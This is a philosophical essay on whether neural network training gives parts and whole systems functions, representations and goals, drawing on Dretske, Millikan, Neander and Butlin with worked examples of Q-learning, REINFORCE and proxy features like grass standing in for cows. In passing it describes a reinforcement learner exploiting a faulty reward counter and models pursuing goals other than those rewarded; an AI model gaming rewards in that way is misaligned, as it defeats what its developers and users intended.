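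Dennett's objection is not a serious problem for functions, as opposed to reasons. Selected-effects theorists already hold that evolution gives the hatchling's visual state a function, and nobody doubts that the thermostat's strip has one. If learning is only one source of functions, training can still be a source. The comparison with design is a more serious problem, because an engineer could have counted how often A was active on pandas and set the weight herself. A's correlation with pandas would explain that weight too, but only through her beliefs and desires. In training, the correlation affects the weight through multiplication and addition, and no one has to notice it. Dretske's contrast between the strip and the bird depends on this difference.

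### Whether the function explains anything

Ludwig's most serious objection is about timing. On Dretske's account, a state gets its function by coming to cause a movement because it indicates some condition. The state already causes the movement by the time it has the function, so the function can't explain why it does. The explanation is that the state indicated the condition in the past. A defender might say that the function at least points to the facts that explain the connection, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then simply mention those facts.

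This is a strong objection to Dretske's main project, which was to show that what our beliefs represent helps to explain what we do, but a weak objection to the claim that learning gives states functions. A heart's function doesn't explain why hearts exist either, because the function consists in the history that explains it. Similarly, A's weight rose by 0.2 because A was active on pandas. Saying that A now has the function of responding to pandas specifies what counts as a correct response by A, and doesn't add another cause of the change.

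Dretske never said exactly what he meant by a function, and Stich complains that he relies on our intuitive grasp of the idea instead of analysing it. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle argued that this was a mistake, because the notion he implicitly used doesn't fit the findings on operant conditioning, the kind of learning his account depends on. She suggested repairing it by looking at how learning changes the brain. She also concluded that we can explain behaviour with only two sorts of fact: which conditions in the world correlate with activity in a circuit, and which movement that activity causes. On her view, an animal's goals sometimes help to identify those conditions.

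Her repair is easier to carry out in a network than in a brain, since a programmer can record every change to every weight and work out which pictures caused it. Her two facts are also easy to state for A, which is active mostly on pandas and makes "panda" more probable. Suppose someone damages A's incoming weights so that it responds to wheels. A is now active on wheels and makes "panda" more probable. These two facts describe A as well as the original two did, and they may be all we need to predict the network's output. But to know that A has broken, we also have to know how it got its connection.

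## From the functions of parts to the goals of a whole system

On Butlin's account, a system has a goal only if it has learned to do things because of what they make possible later. A hungry animal, for example, may leave a little food behind because the path ahead leads to more. A heart can beat well or badly, but it doesn't beat weakly now so that it can beat strongly later.

Butlin's argument starts from the objection that Dretske's conditions would make AlexNet an agent. Butlin thinks this must be wrong, because AlexNet doesn't pursue anything. Even if its labels affected which pictures it saw next, it couldn't learn to use the effect, because training compares each label only with the correct one for the same picture.

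This explains the verdict on AlexNet more than it proves it. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also observe that people don't usually consider image classifiers to be agents, but a follower of Dretske could insist that giving a label is a very simple action. Much depends, then, on whether the extra requirement marks a real difference in how behaviour comes about. On what Butlin calls the instrumental view, something is an agent if and only if

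- it responds differently to different inputs, at least some of the time, and learning helped to shape these responses
- the process that shaped them is influenced by information about how its outputs affect its later inputs, and functions to promote a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

He intends this to be an account of goals too, since on his view all agents have goals and nothing else does.

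### An action that pays later

Imagine a game with two positions. At the start, a player can take 5 points, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door the player can collect 10 points, and then the game ends. DQN's training rule would shift its estimate for each action in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Let γ be 0.9, let every estimate start at zero, and let each update move an estimate half of the way that the error indicates. If the system tries both routes in every round, its estimates change like this:

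| Round | Open the door | Collect 10 behind the door | Take 5 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 | 4.69 |
| After many rounds | 9 | 10 | 5 |

In the first round, opening the door gains nothing, because the system doesn't yet expect any points behind it. In the second round, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and half of that is 2.25. The estimate stops rising at 9, where the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. By then the system prefers the door, although opening it has never earned a point. (It has to explore to get this far. If it took the 5 points in its first game and then always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would never open the door.)

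The preference depends on what is behind the door. If we remove the 10 points and continue training, the estimate for the door falls to zero and the system takes the 5 points instead. It would also take the 5 points if γ were below 0.5. A supervised learner trained with "open the door" as the correct answer would learn to open it even if the room behind it were empty. This seems to be a real difference between the two kinds of training that Dretske's conditions miss.

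The learning rule doesn't have to include the next position explicitly. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many games and averages the total reward that followed each action. The door would also score 9 under this method, though the system keeps no record of where the door leads. The R-Max method builds tables of what follows each action and the reward for each position, then uses them to look several steps ahead. Butlin counts all three kinds of system as agents. They become agents gradually, because their choices are random at first and can't be explained by learning. DQN trains on one Atari game at a time and loses its skill at that game when it trains on another, so its goal would be a high score in a particular game.

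### Slot machines and ready-made maps

Some systems that researchers study alongside reinforcement learners fail the test. In a bandit problem, a player faces a row of slot machines that pay out at random and has to find out which pays best. Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the player faces next. But a good player will sometimes pull a lever that looks worse because it knows little about that lever, giving up likely winnings now to learn something that may help it win more later. The pull changes only the player's information, not the machines, but it isn't obvious why that should matter to whether the player has a goal.

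Butlin also denies that planning programs are agents, but for a different reason. If a programmer supplies a complete model of the door game, a planner can work out the best route and open the door the first time it plays. But Butlin argues that it has little autonomy because it hasn't learned anything. He would say the same of a robot programmed to take an efficient route through one particular maze.

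This is harder to accept given what Butlin says about systems that learn their own model. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners which use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The planner also searches ahead. It relies on its programmer's knowledge of where the door leads, which may be a good reason to credit the programmer with the route. But DQN also depends on people for its target, since they chose the game score as its reward. DQN learns the means by itself, but people supplied the end in both cases.

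### A copy that behaves identically

Suppose we record what a trained reinforcement learner does in every position and use the records as correct answers for a second network. At the start the answer is "open the door", and behind the door it is "collect". After enough supervised training, the second network makes all the same moves. Butlin says this copy is not an agent, because being an agent depends on a system's history and the copy's own training was not affected by what its moves led to. We can say that the copy opens the door for the sake of the 10 points, but he regards this as only an interpretation of the answers it learned to reproduce.

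In practice, copies are rarely perfect. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes language agents trained by imitation as brittle in situations their examples don't cover. That is a reason to prefer reinforcement learning in many applications, but it doesn't help with a copy that behaves identically.

We could instead change the game and see which network adapts. *Agency from a causal perspective* suggests that this kind of test can help discover agents. If we take away the 10 points and let both networks go on training, the reinforcement learner switches to the 5 points, while the copy keeps opening the door as long as that is the answer it is trained to give. However, if the answers come from a reinforcement learner that is still training, the copy will eventually switch too. If both networks have stopped learning, neither switches. The test therefore detects an undisputed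 difference between two ways of learning, but it doesn't show that the difference remains in the finished networks.

Millikan's theory of function gives some support to the idea that the copy's disposition to open the door has the function of leading to points. The copy has this disposition because the original did, and the original had it because opening the door had led to 10 points. The copy therefore seems to belong to a family of copies that exists because of what earlier members did. Similarly, a foal's heart has a function even though only its ancestors' hearts have been through selection. Butlin can reply that a disposition may have a function without the whole system having a goal. But both networks open the door because doing so earned 10 points. Butlin's verdict is more convincing if the answers came from a person who solved the game on paper, because that person's knowledge would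 then be part of the explanation, as a designer's knowledge is for a thermostat.

We can also distinguish what a system is able to do from what it is trying to do. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, argue that reinforcement learners can have a kind of ability that rule-following programs lack, because reinforcement learners acquire their abilities through practice and feedback. They accept that an exact physical duplicate of a creature would have all of the creature's abilities. The copy in the door game isn't a physical duplicate, but it presumably has the same ability to win. Someone who agrees with Butlin would have to say that the copy wins without trying to.

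A system trained to copy how a learner improves is a harder case for him than one trained to copy only the learner's finished behaviour. In algorithm distillation, researchers train a transformer on long records of reinforcement learners improving at their tasks, including the rewards they received. The training is supervised, since the transformer only has to predict each recorded action. But Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that the finished transformer can connect past rewards with the observations and actions that came before them, and that this affects what it does next. After finding nothing behind the door several times, such a system might start taking the 5 points, without any change to its weights. It would then be learning from the consequences of its own actions, so the instrumental view should probably count it as an agent, and it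 would be too simple to rule out agency in every system trained by supervised learning.

### Language models that train on their own outputs

In 2022, Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict the next word were agents. When people use such a model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so the model would benefit from choosing words for what they make possible later. But it had no opportunity to learn this in training, because the next word always came from an existing text, whatever the model had predicted. Butlin also denied that translation programs that compare several complete sentences before choosing one were agents, because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on later inputs.

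Most developers now train language models to do more than predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an ancestor of today's chatbots. People ranked different answers to the same prompt, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for training InstructGPT. The developers call this a "bandit environment" because the model receives a prompt, gives one answer, gets a reward, and the episode ends. If Butlin is right about bandits, this training did not give InstructGPT goals.

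But we can describe a language model's answer as a single output or as a series of several hundred. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token changes the input for the next. *AgentRL* (2025) treats a complete sequence of tokens as one action and calculates its probability by multiplying its tokens' probabilities. InstructGPT's training included a separate penalty at each token for departing too far from the earlier model.

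A multiplication problem shows what training can do at the level of tokens. Suppose we ask a model for 17 × 24 and give it a reward of 1 if it ends with 408. Half the time it guesses immediately, and 20 per cent of those guesses are right. The other half of the time it starts by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, and it is right in 90 per cent of those attempts. Its average reward is 0.55. A simple method called REINFORCE makes choices that led to more reward than usual more likely, and those that led to less reward less likely. On average, starting with the working gets 0.35 more than the overall average, and guessing gets 0.35 less. The model therefore becomes more likely to write the working first, though we never rewarded the working itself. The working helped because later tokens could use it, just as opening the door helped because of the 10 points behind it.

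REINFORCE assigns the final reward to the choices that came before it, without predicting what each token will lead to. Monte Carlo control works in much the same way, and Butlin accepts it as sufficient for agency. By contrast, if most texts on the internet gave the answer without showing any working, prediction training would make the model less likely to show its working, even if this meant more mistakes.

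Recent training also lets models act on things other than their own text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, distinguish training that ends after a single response from training that continues over many steps, in which a model may search the web, run a program or change a file. Several descriptions of such training have the structure of the door game:

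- In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the model takes many turns, each followed by a new observation, and gets one reward between 0 and 1 at the end.
- In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model receives a goal in ordinary language, writes out some reasoning, acts and sees the result. It earns a reward only if it completes the task.
- In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, and adjusts it to earn as much discounted reward as possible.

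A model fixing a program may get no reward for running a test, but the error message shows which line to change. If training makes the model more likely to run the test because the test provides this information, the model meets both of Butlin's conditions. By 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* was describing reinforcement learning as the basis of modern reasoning models, so his 2022 conclusion doesn't apply to models trained this way.

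But the word "agent" on a product doesn't show how its makers trained it. In late 2025, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* reported that most language agents learned by imitating examples from people or from stronger models. These would be copies in Butlin's sense. Other methods fall between imitation and reinforcement learning. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a task many times, discard the failures and use ordinary supervised training on the successes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this amounts to supervised training in which each attempt counts in proportion to its reward. The weight changes have the same form as in imitation, but the examples are the model's own outputs, kept because of their results. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, according to *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), the examples don't depend on the current model. Whether the examples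 depend on the model seems to matter more for goals than whether the number used in training is called a loss or a reward.

Some evidence also suggests that feedback training gives models a function other than prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that chatbots trained on human feedback were worse at predicting text than the models they came from, and that retraining them to predict did not fully restore this ability. This loss doesn't show that the models have goals, because a bandit learner could lose the same ability.

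If a tool-using model has a goal, that goal is hard to identify. Chai and Railton note that the people who operate AI agents mostly set the agents' goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. Training can cover thousands of different instructions, so perhaps the model acquires the general goal of completing whatever task it receives. Each particular goal would then get its function from the mechanism that produced it, as a chameleon's colour does even if no chameleon has shown that colour before. This assumes that the model pursues what training rewarded, but it may pursue something else.

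### Goals that no reward captures

Butlin ties goals to a specific kind of feedback, which in reinforcement learning is a single number. Some researchers believe such a number can represent any goal, an idea called the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that the hypothesis holds only for preferences that satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person who cares about both happiness and justice might be unable to rank some outcomes in this way.

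Another axiom excludes some common attitudes to risk. The economist Maurice Allais noticed that many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If u(x) is the reward for winning x million, choosing the certain million requires

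0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

and choosing the 10 per cent chance of five million requires the opposite. No system that maximises its average reward can have both preferences, whatever rewards we assign.

These examples show that some goals are not goals of maximising reward. This is compatible with the claim about DQN, because a system trained to maximise reward could still have goals. The examples are more of a problem for the claim that *only* systems of this kind have goals, though Butlin could allow for feedback more complicated than a single number.

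Sripada gives reward an even larger role in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, arguing that the reward function fixes what a reinforcement learner seeks for its own sake. An agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes may end up with grapes by mistake or through ignorance. But it cannot knowingly and competently choose them over cheese, and it cannot learn to want them more through reinforcement learning.

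This fits an agent that accurately estimates its future reward and acts on that estimate. It fits less well with a network whose training has ended. In the usual kind of training, as Butlin notes, the reward changes the weights only after the network has processed its input, so it doesn't affect that processing. The network never needs to contain a description of the reward function. What it seeks depends on the lasting effects of those weight changes, which we can't determine just from the reward the programmer chose.

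### Whether agency depends on where we draw the line

A more radical view is that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until we make some choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from four conditions for agency: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that as its goal. Behaviour alone can't rule this out, because any behaviour is consistent with some goal, and even with a reward that is always zero.

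This is a good objection to inferring goals from behaviour, but Butlin looks at how the behaviour came about. The broken thermostat didn't come to set 20 degrees by learning what that would lead to, and a rock didn't learn to roll downhill. Abel and colleagues could answer that requiring a history of learning is itself one of the choices they have in mind. But we also have to choose what "igneous" means, and that choice doesn't change how any rock formed.

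Their point about boundaries is harder to answer. They cite Nan Jiang's argument that we could draw the boundary around all of a learning system's network or around only its last few layers, and that the best policy can change as a result. Even AlexNet's layers can be treated as successive moves by one system, since each layer changes the input to the next and backpropagation adjusts the early layers for what they lead to. We can object that nothing outside AlexNet responds to those moves. But the same is true of a language model working out 17 × 24, apart from the program that adds each token to its input. When a model runs a test and reads an error message, the computer it is working on has responded, and only a very strange boundary would make that computer part of the model. The case for goals is therefore stronger for models that learned by using tools than for models that learned only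 by writing out their reasoning.

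## Whether a trained function is to lower the loss, track a proxy or serve the designer

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past its eyes, which are usually flies. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the frog's detector is for flies, for food or for small, dark, moving things. The answer determines which snaps are mistakes. When a frog snaps at a bit of black plastic flicked past it, the detector has gone wrong if it is for food, but has worked correctly if it is for small, dark, moving things.

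The panda network raises the same problem. Unit A got its connection because it was mostly active on pictures labeled "panda". But those pictures also showed pandas, and probably dark patches around eyes. If training gave A a function, we should be able to say whether that function concerns the label, pandas or dark patches.

### Why selection doesn't seem to decide

The best-known form of the argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor assumes that, where frogs live, the small, dark, moving things are exactly the flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things are then the same behaviour and help a frog equally, so we can describe what natural selection favoured in either way. Fodor concludes that the function of the frog's detector depends on which description we choose, so it can't settle what the frog's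 inner state represents.

Sober's distinction between selection of a thing and selection for a property answers part of this question, because the heart was selected for pumping blood and not for the thump it makes. The frog's detector is a harder case. It helped frogs feed *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, so both effects contributed to its selection. Neander gave the example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen. This let them climb higher to richer pasture, which made them healthier and more likely to breed. Every step helped the alteration spread, so all the steps seem to belong to its function.

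Dretske found a similar problem in sea bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, line up with magnetic north, and this guides the bacteria down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. This is an error if the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria can find the sediment only through the field, so any selection for indicating low oxygen was also selection for indicating the field's direction.

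### Cows that are always on grass

Suppose a company wants a network that picks out photographs of cows. In its training set, every cow is standing on grass, and no other picture contains grass. The network might learn to detect either cows or grass.

Let f and g be two rules for labelling pictures. If the training pictures are x₁ to xₙ and their labels are y₁ to yₙ, the loss for f is

loss(f) = [e(f(x₁), y₁) + … + e(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

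where e measures the error on one picture. If f and g give the same output for every training picture, each term for f equals the matching term for g, so the two losses are equal. This is true for any measure of error and any number of pictures, and it doesn't matter how differently the rules would label a cow on a beach. It also covers a rule that simply memorises the training pictures.

The loss alone therefore can't explain why training produced one rule and not the other. One rule may still be more likely, because gradient descent changes weights, and the slope of the loss for each weight depends on how the network computes its answer. A network might have a unit for cow shapes and a unit for grass, each with activity 1 on every cow picture and 0 on the others, where a bias sets the output. As in the panda network, each weight changes in proportion to its unit's activity, so both weights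 always change by the same amount. If the shape weight starts at 0.3 and the grass weight at 0.1, then without weight decay the shape weight will still be 0.2 larger after a million steps.

The layout of the network can matter more than the starting weights. Grass usually fills more of a picture than a cow does, so suppose that the grass unit has activity 3 and the shape unit has activity 1. Each training step then changes the grass weight three times as much as the shape weight. If both weights start at zero, the grass weight is always three times the shape weight. It also multiplies an activity three times as large, so grass supplies nine tenths of the evidence for "cow".

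A preference for simple solutions can push in the same direction. Say that the two units together must add 2 to the total on every cow picture, and that training penalises the sum of the squared weights:

| Rule | Shape weight | Grass weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Grass only | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Lowest penalty | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

All three rules give the same answers in training, but detecting cows by their shape alone costs nine times as much as detecting the grass. The cheapest rule is again a mixture of nine parts grass to one part cow. (Once we count the penalty as part of the loss, the three rules no longer have equal losses. The proof covers only the part of the loss that compares answers with labels.)

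The same difficulty affects attempts to learn what networks represent by comparing them. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that large models develop increasingly similar inner states because they all approximate one underlying reality. To measure the similarity, researchers check whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Fodor's work to argue that such measurements can't establish what the inner states represent. In the cow example, a network with only the shape unit and a network with only the grass unit would agree perfectly about which training pictures are alike, though the first detects cows and the second detects grass. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations and that many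 of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this.

### Selection or only constraint

Feedback explains why the grass unit in the cow network has a strong connection to "cow". If grass had been just as common in the other pictures, the unit would have got no lasting connection, just as unit B in the panda network got none. The grass unit's connection is also stronger than the shape unit's. If the starting weights explain that difference, it isn't due to selection, because nothing that either unit did caused it.

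Selection can still act on the alternatives that exist, even when they are limited. Frogs can't see how nutritious something is, so natural selection never had a frog with a nutrition detector to favour. This limit helps explain why frogs have the detector they do, but that detector still spread because it helped them get food. Similarly, the cow network's layout gave the grass unit an advantage, while the feedback explains why training used the unit at all.

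Weight decay is closer to selection, because it acts on the weights throughout training. The experiments on modular addition showed that it can favour a circuit because the circuit gives right answers with small weights. The grass unit can do its job with small weights only because it happens to respond strongly. If the cows had filled the pictures, the shape unit would have had the advantage. So weight decay may have selected for doing the job with small weights, without selecting for detecting grass rather than cows.

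Even when we know which detector training produced, we may not know what the detector is for. Philosophers agree on what makes a frog snap, but they disagree about the function of the frog's detector. Their answers also imply different functions for the detector in a network that relies on grass.

### What the later part of the network needs

Millikan's answer depends on what uses the signal. In the frog, the user is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue, and its function is to get food. When it did so in the past, there was food where the frog snapped. Millikan concludes that the signal represents food at that place, so a frog that snaps at plastic is responding to a false signal. She treats the bacteria in the same way, since the mechanisms that use the magnets work properly only if the magnets point towards less oxygen.

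The part of the network that turns the grass unit's activity into an output is the user of that activity. Raising the probability of "cow" lowered the loss when the picture had that label. Those pictures also contained grass, but the loss compares the output with the label and has no term for grass. On this account, the unit's activity represents a cow, or at least a picture that people would label "cow". If the unit is active when the picture shows an empty meadow, its signal is false, and the company would probably agree.

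An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry objects that the same problem arises when we look at the user, because we can describe the frog as turning towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan also needs to claim that food is what explains the past successes. A claim of this kind is easier to defend about a network, since programmers can read the formula that determined success.

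Critics also complain that the theory makes the frog's signal represent too much. A fly feeds a frog only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is nearby, so they argue that the theory would make the signal about healthy flies far from crows. Millikan replies that the signal could represent those conditions only if the frog's visual system received some sign of them, and it doesn't. By the same reasoning, the grass unit doesn't represent "a cow, labelled by someone who was paying attention", because nothing in the picture shows whether the labeller was attentive.

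Frogs also need oxygen and gravity to catch food. Defenders of Millikan can exclude both, because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. This reply would exclude the electricity that runs the network, but not the grass, which was present exactly when the unit was active. To exclude the grass, they would have to argue that it doesn't explain why the answer "cow" was right.

This approach works only once the network has a user with a function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that theories like Millikan's explain what a state represents within a system already organised to use it, but can't also explain how this organisation first arose. At the start of training, the output weights are random and have no function. These weights and the units they draw on acquire a history of feedback together, so the approach is much more plausible for a finished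 network than for one in its first few training steps.

### What the detector responds to

On Neander's theory, natural selection can't have favoured a visual system for a sensitivity it never had. Past frogs' visual systems responded to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutrition. The frog's signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the plastic doesn't fool the frog's vision. Error is still possible, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand.

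Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, imaginary creatures, supports this approach. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they look at something red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents an absence of snorf. But a kimu might never have encountered a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. It seems more natural to say that the state represents red. Millikan accepts what her theory implies and replies that a state need not represent its cause.

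On Neander's theory, the grass unit's function is to respond to grass. Painting the cow out of a picture wouldn't change the unit's activity. When the network labels an empty meadow "cow", its answer is wrong, but the unit has performed its function. This description would help someone fix the network, because it points to the training photographs rather than the unit.

We might still ask whether the unit is for grass or only for green pixels. For such cases, Neander adds the condition that a system represents a thing if it responds to the thing by responding to nearer signs of it, and selection favoured responding to the signs because that was a means of responding to the thing. The network responds to grass by responding to green pixels, so the unit represents grass, and a photograph of a green carpet can cause it to misrepresent the carpet as grass. The condition doesn't imply that the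 unit represents cows, because cows don't make the pixels green.

A network that detects cows by a mix of grass and cow shapes fits none of these descriptions neatly. Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog represents small, dark, moving *food*, which combines all the properties that contributed to selection. The equivalent for the network would be "cow on grass". This fits all the training pictures, but it would make "no cow" a correct output for a picture of a cow on a beach.

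Researchers who study the insides of networks face the same choice. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of principle for deciding what a state represents. The first is based on what the state carries information about, and the second on what the system uses it for. Researchers apply the second kind by altering a unit's activity and seeing how the outputs change. If we showed the cow network some empty meadows and some beaches with cows, the first kind would suggest that the unit represents grass. Altering the unit's activity would show that more of it leads to the answer "cow". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the choice between inputs and outputs as part of an unfinished search for the right theory of content.

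In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) warns that a match between a model's states and one part of the world can be a by-product of a match with something else that explains the model's behaviour more directly. The grass unit matches cows only because it matches grass, so grass better explains when the unit is active. But Williams also requires that the match explain the system's success, and cows better explain why the unit's activity led to right answers. Neander's theory uses the first explanation and Millikan's uses the second. Both explanations are true of the same training run, so knowing more about that run wouldn't settle which theory is right.

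### Changing the background

In 1986, Dretske suggested that a creature can represent a definite thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. If a bacterium also used dim light to find the sediment, its function could still be to indicate "north or dim light". If it could keep learning new signs indefinitely, there would be no fixed list of signs for it to indicate, and Dretske thought it would then indicate the lack of oxygen itself.

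Developers can do something like this by photographing cows in different places. Suppose the network has one unit for cow shapes and one for each of k backgrounds, all of which respond equally strongly. Each background appears in an equal share of the cow pictures and in no others. The shape weight changes on every cow picture, while each background weight changes on only one in k. If all the weights start at zero, shape supplies

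k / (k + 1)

of the evidence for "cow". This is half with one background, 80 per cent with four and 90 per cent with nine. The backgrounds do better if their units respond more strongly. If they respond three times as strongly as the shape unit, it takes nine backgrounds just to bring shape up to half.

Varying the pictures therefore works, but gradually. The rule "grass or snow or sand or straw" still fits every training picture, however long the list becomes. Barry Loewer similarly objected to Dretske that a creature stops learning when it dies, having used only a limited number of signs. A network reaches that point at the end of training, when its weights stop changing. Dretske's answer explains why varied pictures lead to a shape detector better than it proves that the detector has only one possible function. It is still useful in practice, because if a network does come to rely on the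 shapes of cows, Millikan's and Neander's accounts will assign it largely the same function.

Fodor later used pairs of properties that always occur together, so no set of pictures could separate them. For example, every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles. One reply is that two properties with exactly the same effects may be one property with two names. Detecting edges is still different from detecting corners, though, and an unfinished drawing could show which a network uses to identify triangles.

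### Accepting more than one answer

Some philosophers think the frog's signal has no single correct description. Dennett sees no problem with this, and David Papineau once accepted it for creatures that lack separate beliefs and desires. Bergman, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, compares it to vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't.

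The comparison fits the cow network fairly well. A cow on grass is a correct case for the unit under every description we have considered, and an empty street is a correct case under none of them. The descriptions differ only on cases like cows on beaches and meadows without cows. Training also excludes most other candidate functions. For example, the unit isn't for detecting wheels, because wheels had nothing to do with its connection.

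This is a reasonable position if we want functions mainly to explain why a part is there. The explanation can include both "it went with cows" and "it responded to grass", so we don't have to choose between them. The position is less satisfactory if we want to use functions to judge when a part has failed, because the disputed cases are often the ones a user most wants to know about. The weights still determine what the network will answer, and the indeterminacy is only about whether that answer counts as a failure.

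### The intention, the formula and the number

Frogs have no designer, but a neural network has makers who *intend* it to do something, such as pick out cows. They write an *objective* for the training program, including a formula for the error. The program then calculates a *measured* loss or reward from the examples it has. Any of these three might seem to give the network its function.

Goldstein and Levinstein say that a weight configuration's function depends on its role in minimising the loss, and that training creates a clear sense of a goal. Their account may be true of the network as a whole, but it doesn't distinguish one part's function from another's, as we saw with single weights.

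Lowering the loss is also hard to treat as the function because people usually use a finished network on unlabeled pictures, so nobody calculates a loss. If the grass unit were for lowering the loss, the unit could then neither succeed nor fail. One could reply that the loss would be low if someone calculated it, but that only means the network's answers would match the labels.

The makers' objective affects the weights only through what the computer calculates. If a company building a cow detector decides that a missed cow should count ten times as much as a false alarm, but the programmer types 1 instead of 10, training will use the 1. Similarly, if a game is meant to give points for reaching the exit but a faulty counter gives them for bumping into a wall, reinforcement learning will favour bumping into the wall.

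A designer's intention affects what training produces only through the choices it leads the designer to make, such as which photographs and which loss formula to use. Suppose two companies run the same program with the same photographs, labels and starting weights. One wants to count cows, and the other wants to find pasture and uses cows as a sign of it. If everything else about the two runs is identical, they end with identical weights. Each company's intention still explains why it chose those photographs and that formula, and perhaps this is enough to give the finished network a function, as a manufacturer's purpose gives one to a thermostat.

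The question matters when the labels don't match what the makers want. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary credit-scoring network called SmartCredit, which takes an applicant's financial records and social media data and produces a score between 1 and 1000. It is trained on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors gave. The bank wants to know how creditworthy people are. But suppose the assessors gave low scores to everyone from a certain neighbourhood, including people who always repaid their loans. SmartCredit would then lower its loss by giving them low scores too, so training would favour the assessors' scores over creditworthiness wherever the two differed in the training data. If SmartCredit's function is to measure creditworthiness, that function must come from the bank's purpose, because training selected for agreement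 with the assessors.

Similarly, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory based on the users of a signal to the lists of numbers that a language program learns for words. Mallory concludes that these lists represent facts about the contexts in which the words appear. Such facts are what the training examples contain, whatever the words refer to.

Random labelling errors don't affect a function in this way. If workers randomly mislabel 5 per cent of the cows, the best the network can do is give "cow" a probability of 0.95 on every cow. It still has to tell cows from everything else, and it can't learn to predict the mistakes, because nothing in the pictures distinguishes the mislabelled cows from the others. But if the workers always label toy cows as cows, the mistakes follow a difference that is visible in the pictures. Training will then strengthen the units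 that lead from a toy cow to the answer "cow". On Millikan's account, this answer will be correct by the standard set by training, even if the company wanted only real cows.

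## What the training of language models selects for

Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next word of existing texts, then adjust it towards answers that people prefer. Many now also reward it on tasks whose results a program can check. The model is scored on something different in each stage, so a part of it may have developed because it helped in one stage and remain because it helps in another.

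### Predicting the next word

In prediction training, or pre-training, the model reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Here the correct answer is the actual next word, whether or not the text is true.

Suppose that the training texts complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" the rest of the time. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of p and "Sydney" the remainder, its average loss is

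−0.8 × ln p − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8. A model that gave it a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 0.93, so training would lower that probability. A model can get an average loss below 0.50 only if something earlier in the text indicates which answer is coming. The answer in an atlas will be "Canberra", while a character in a comedy might not give that answer. Prediction training therefore rewards a model for distinguishing careful writers from careless ones. It rewards knowledge of the capital only because that knowledge helps to predict what people write.

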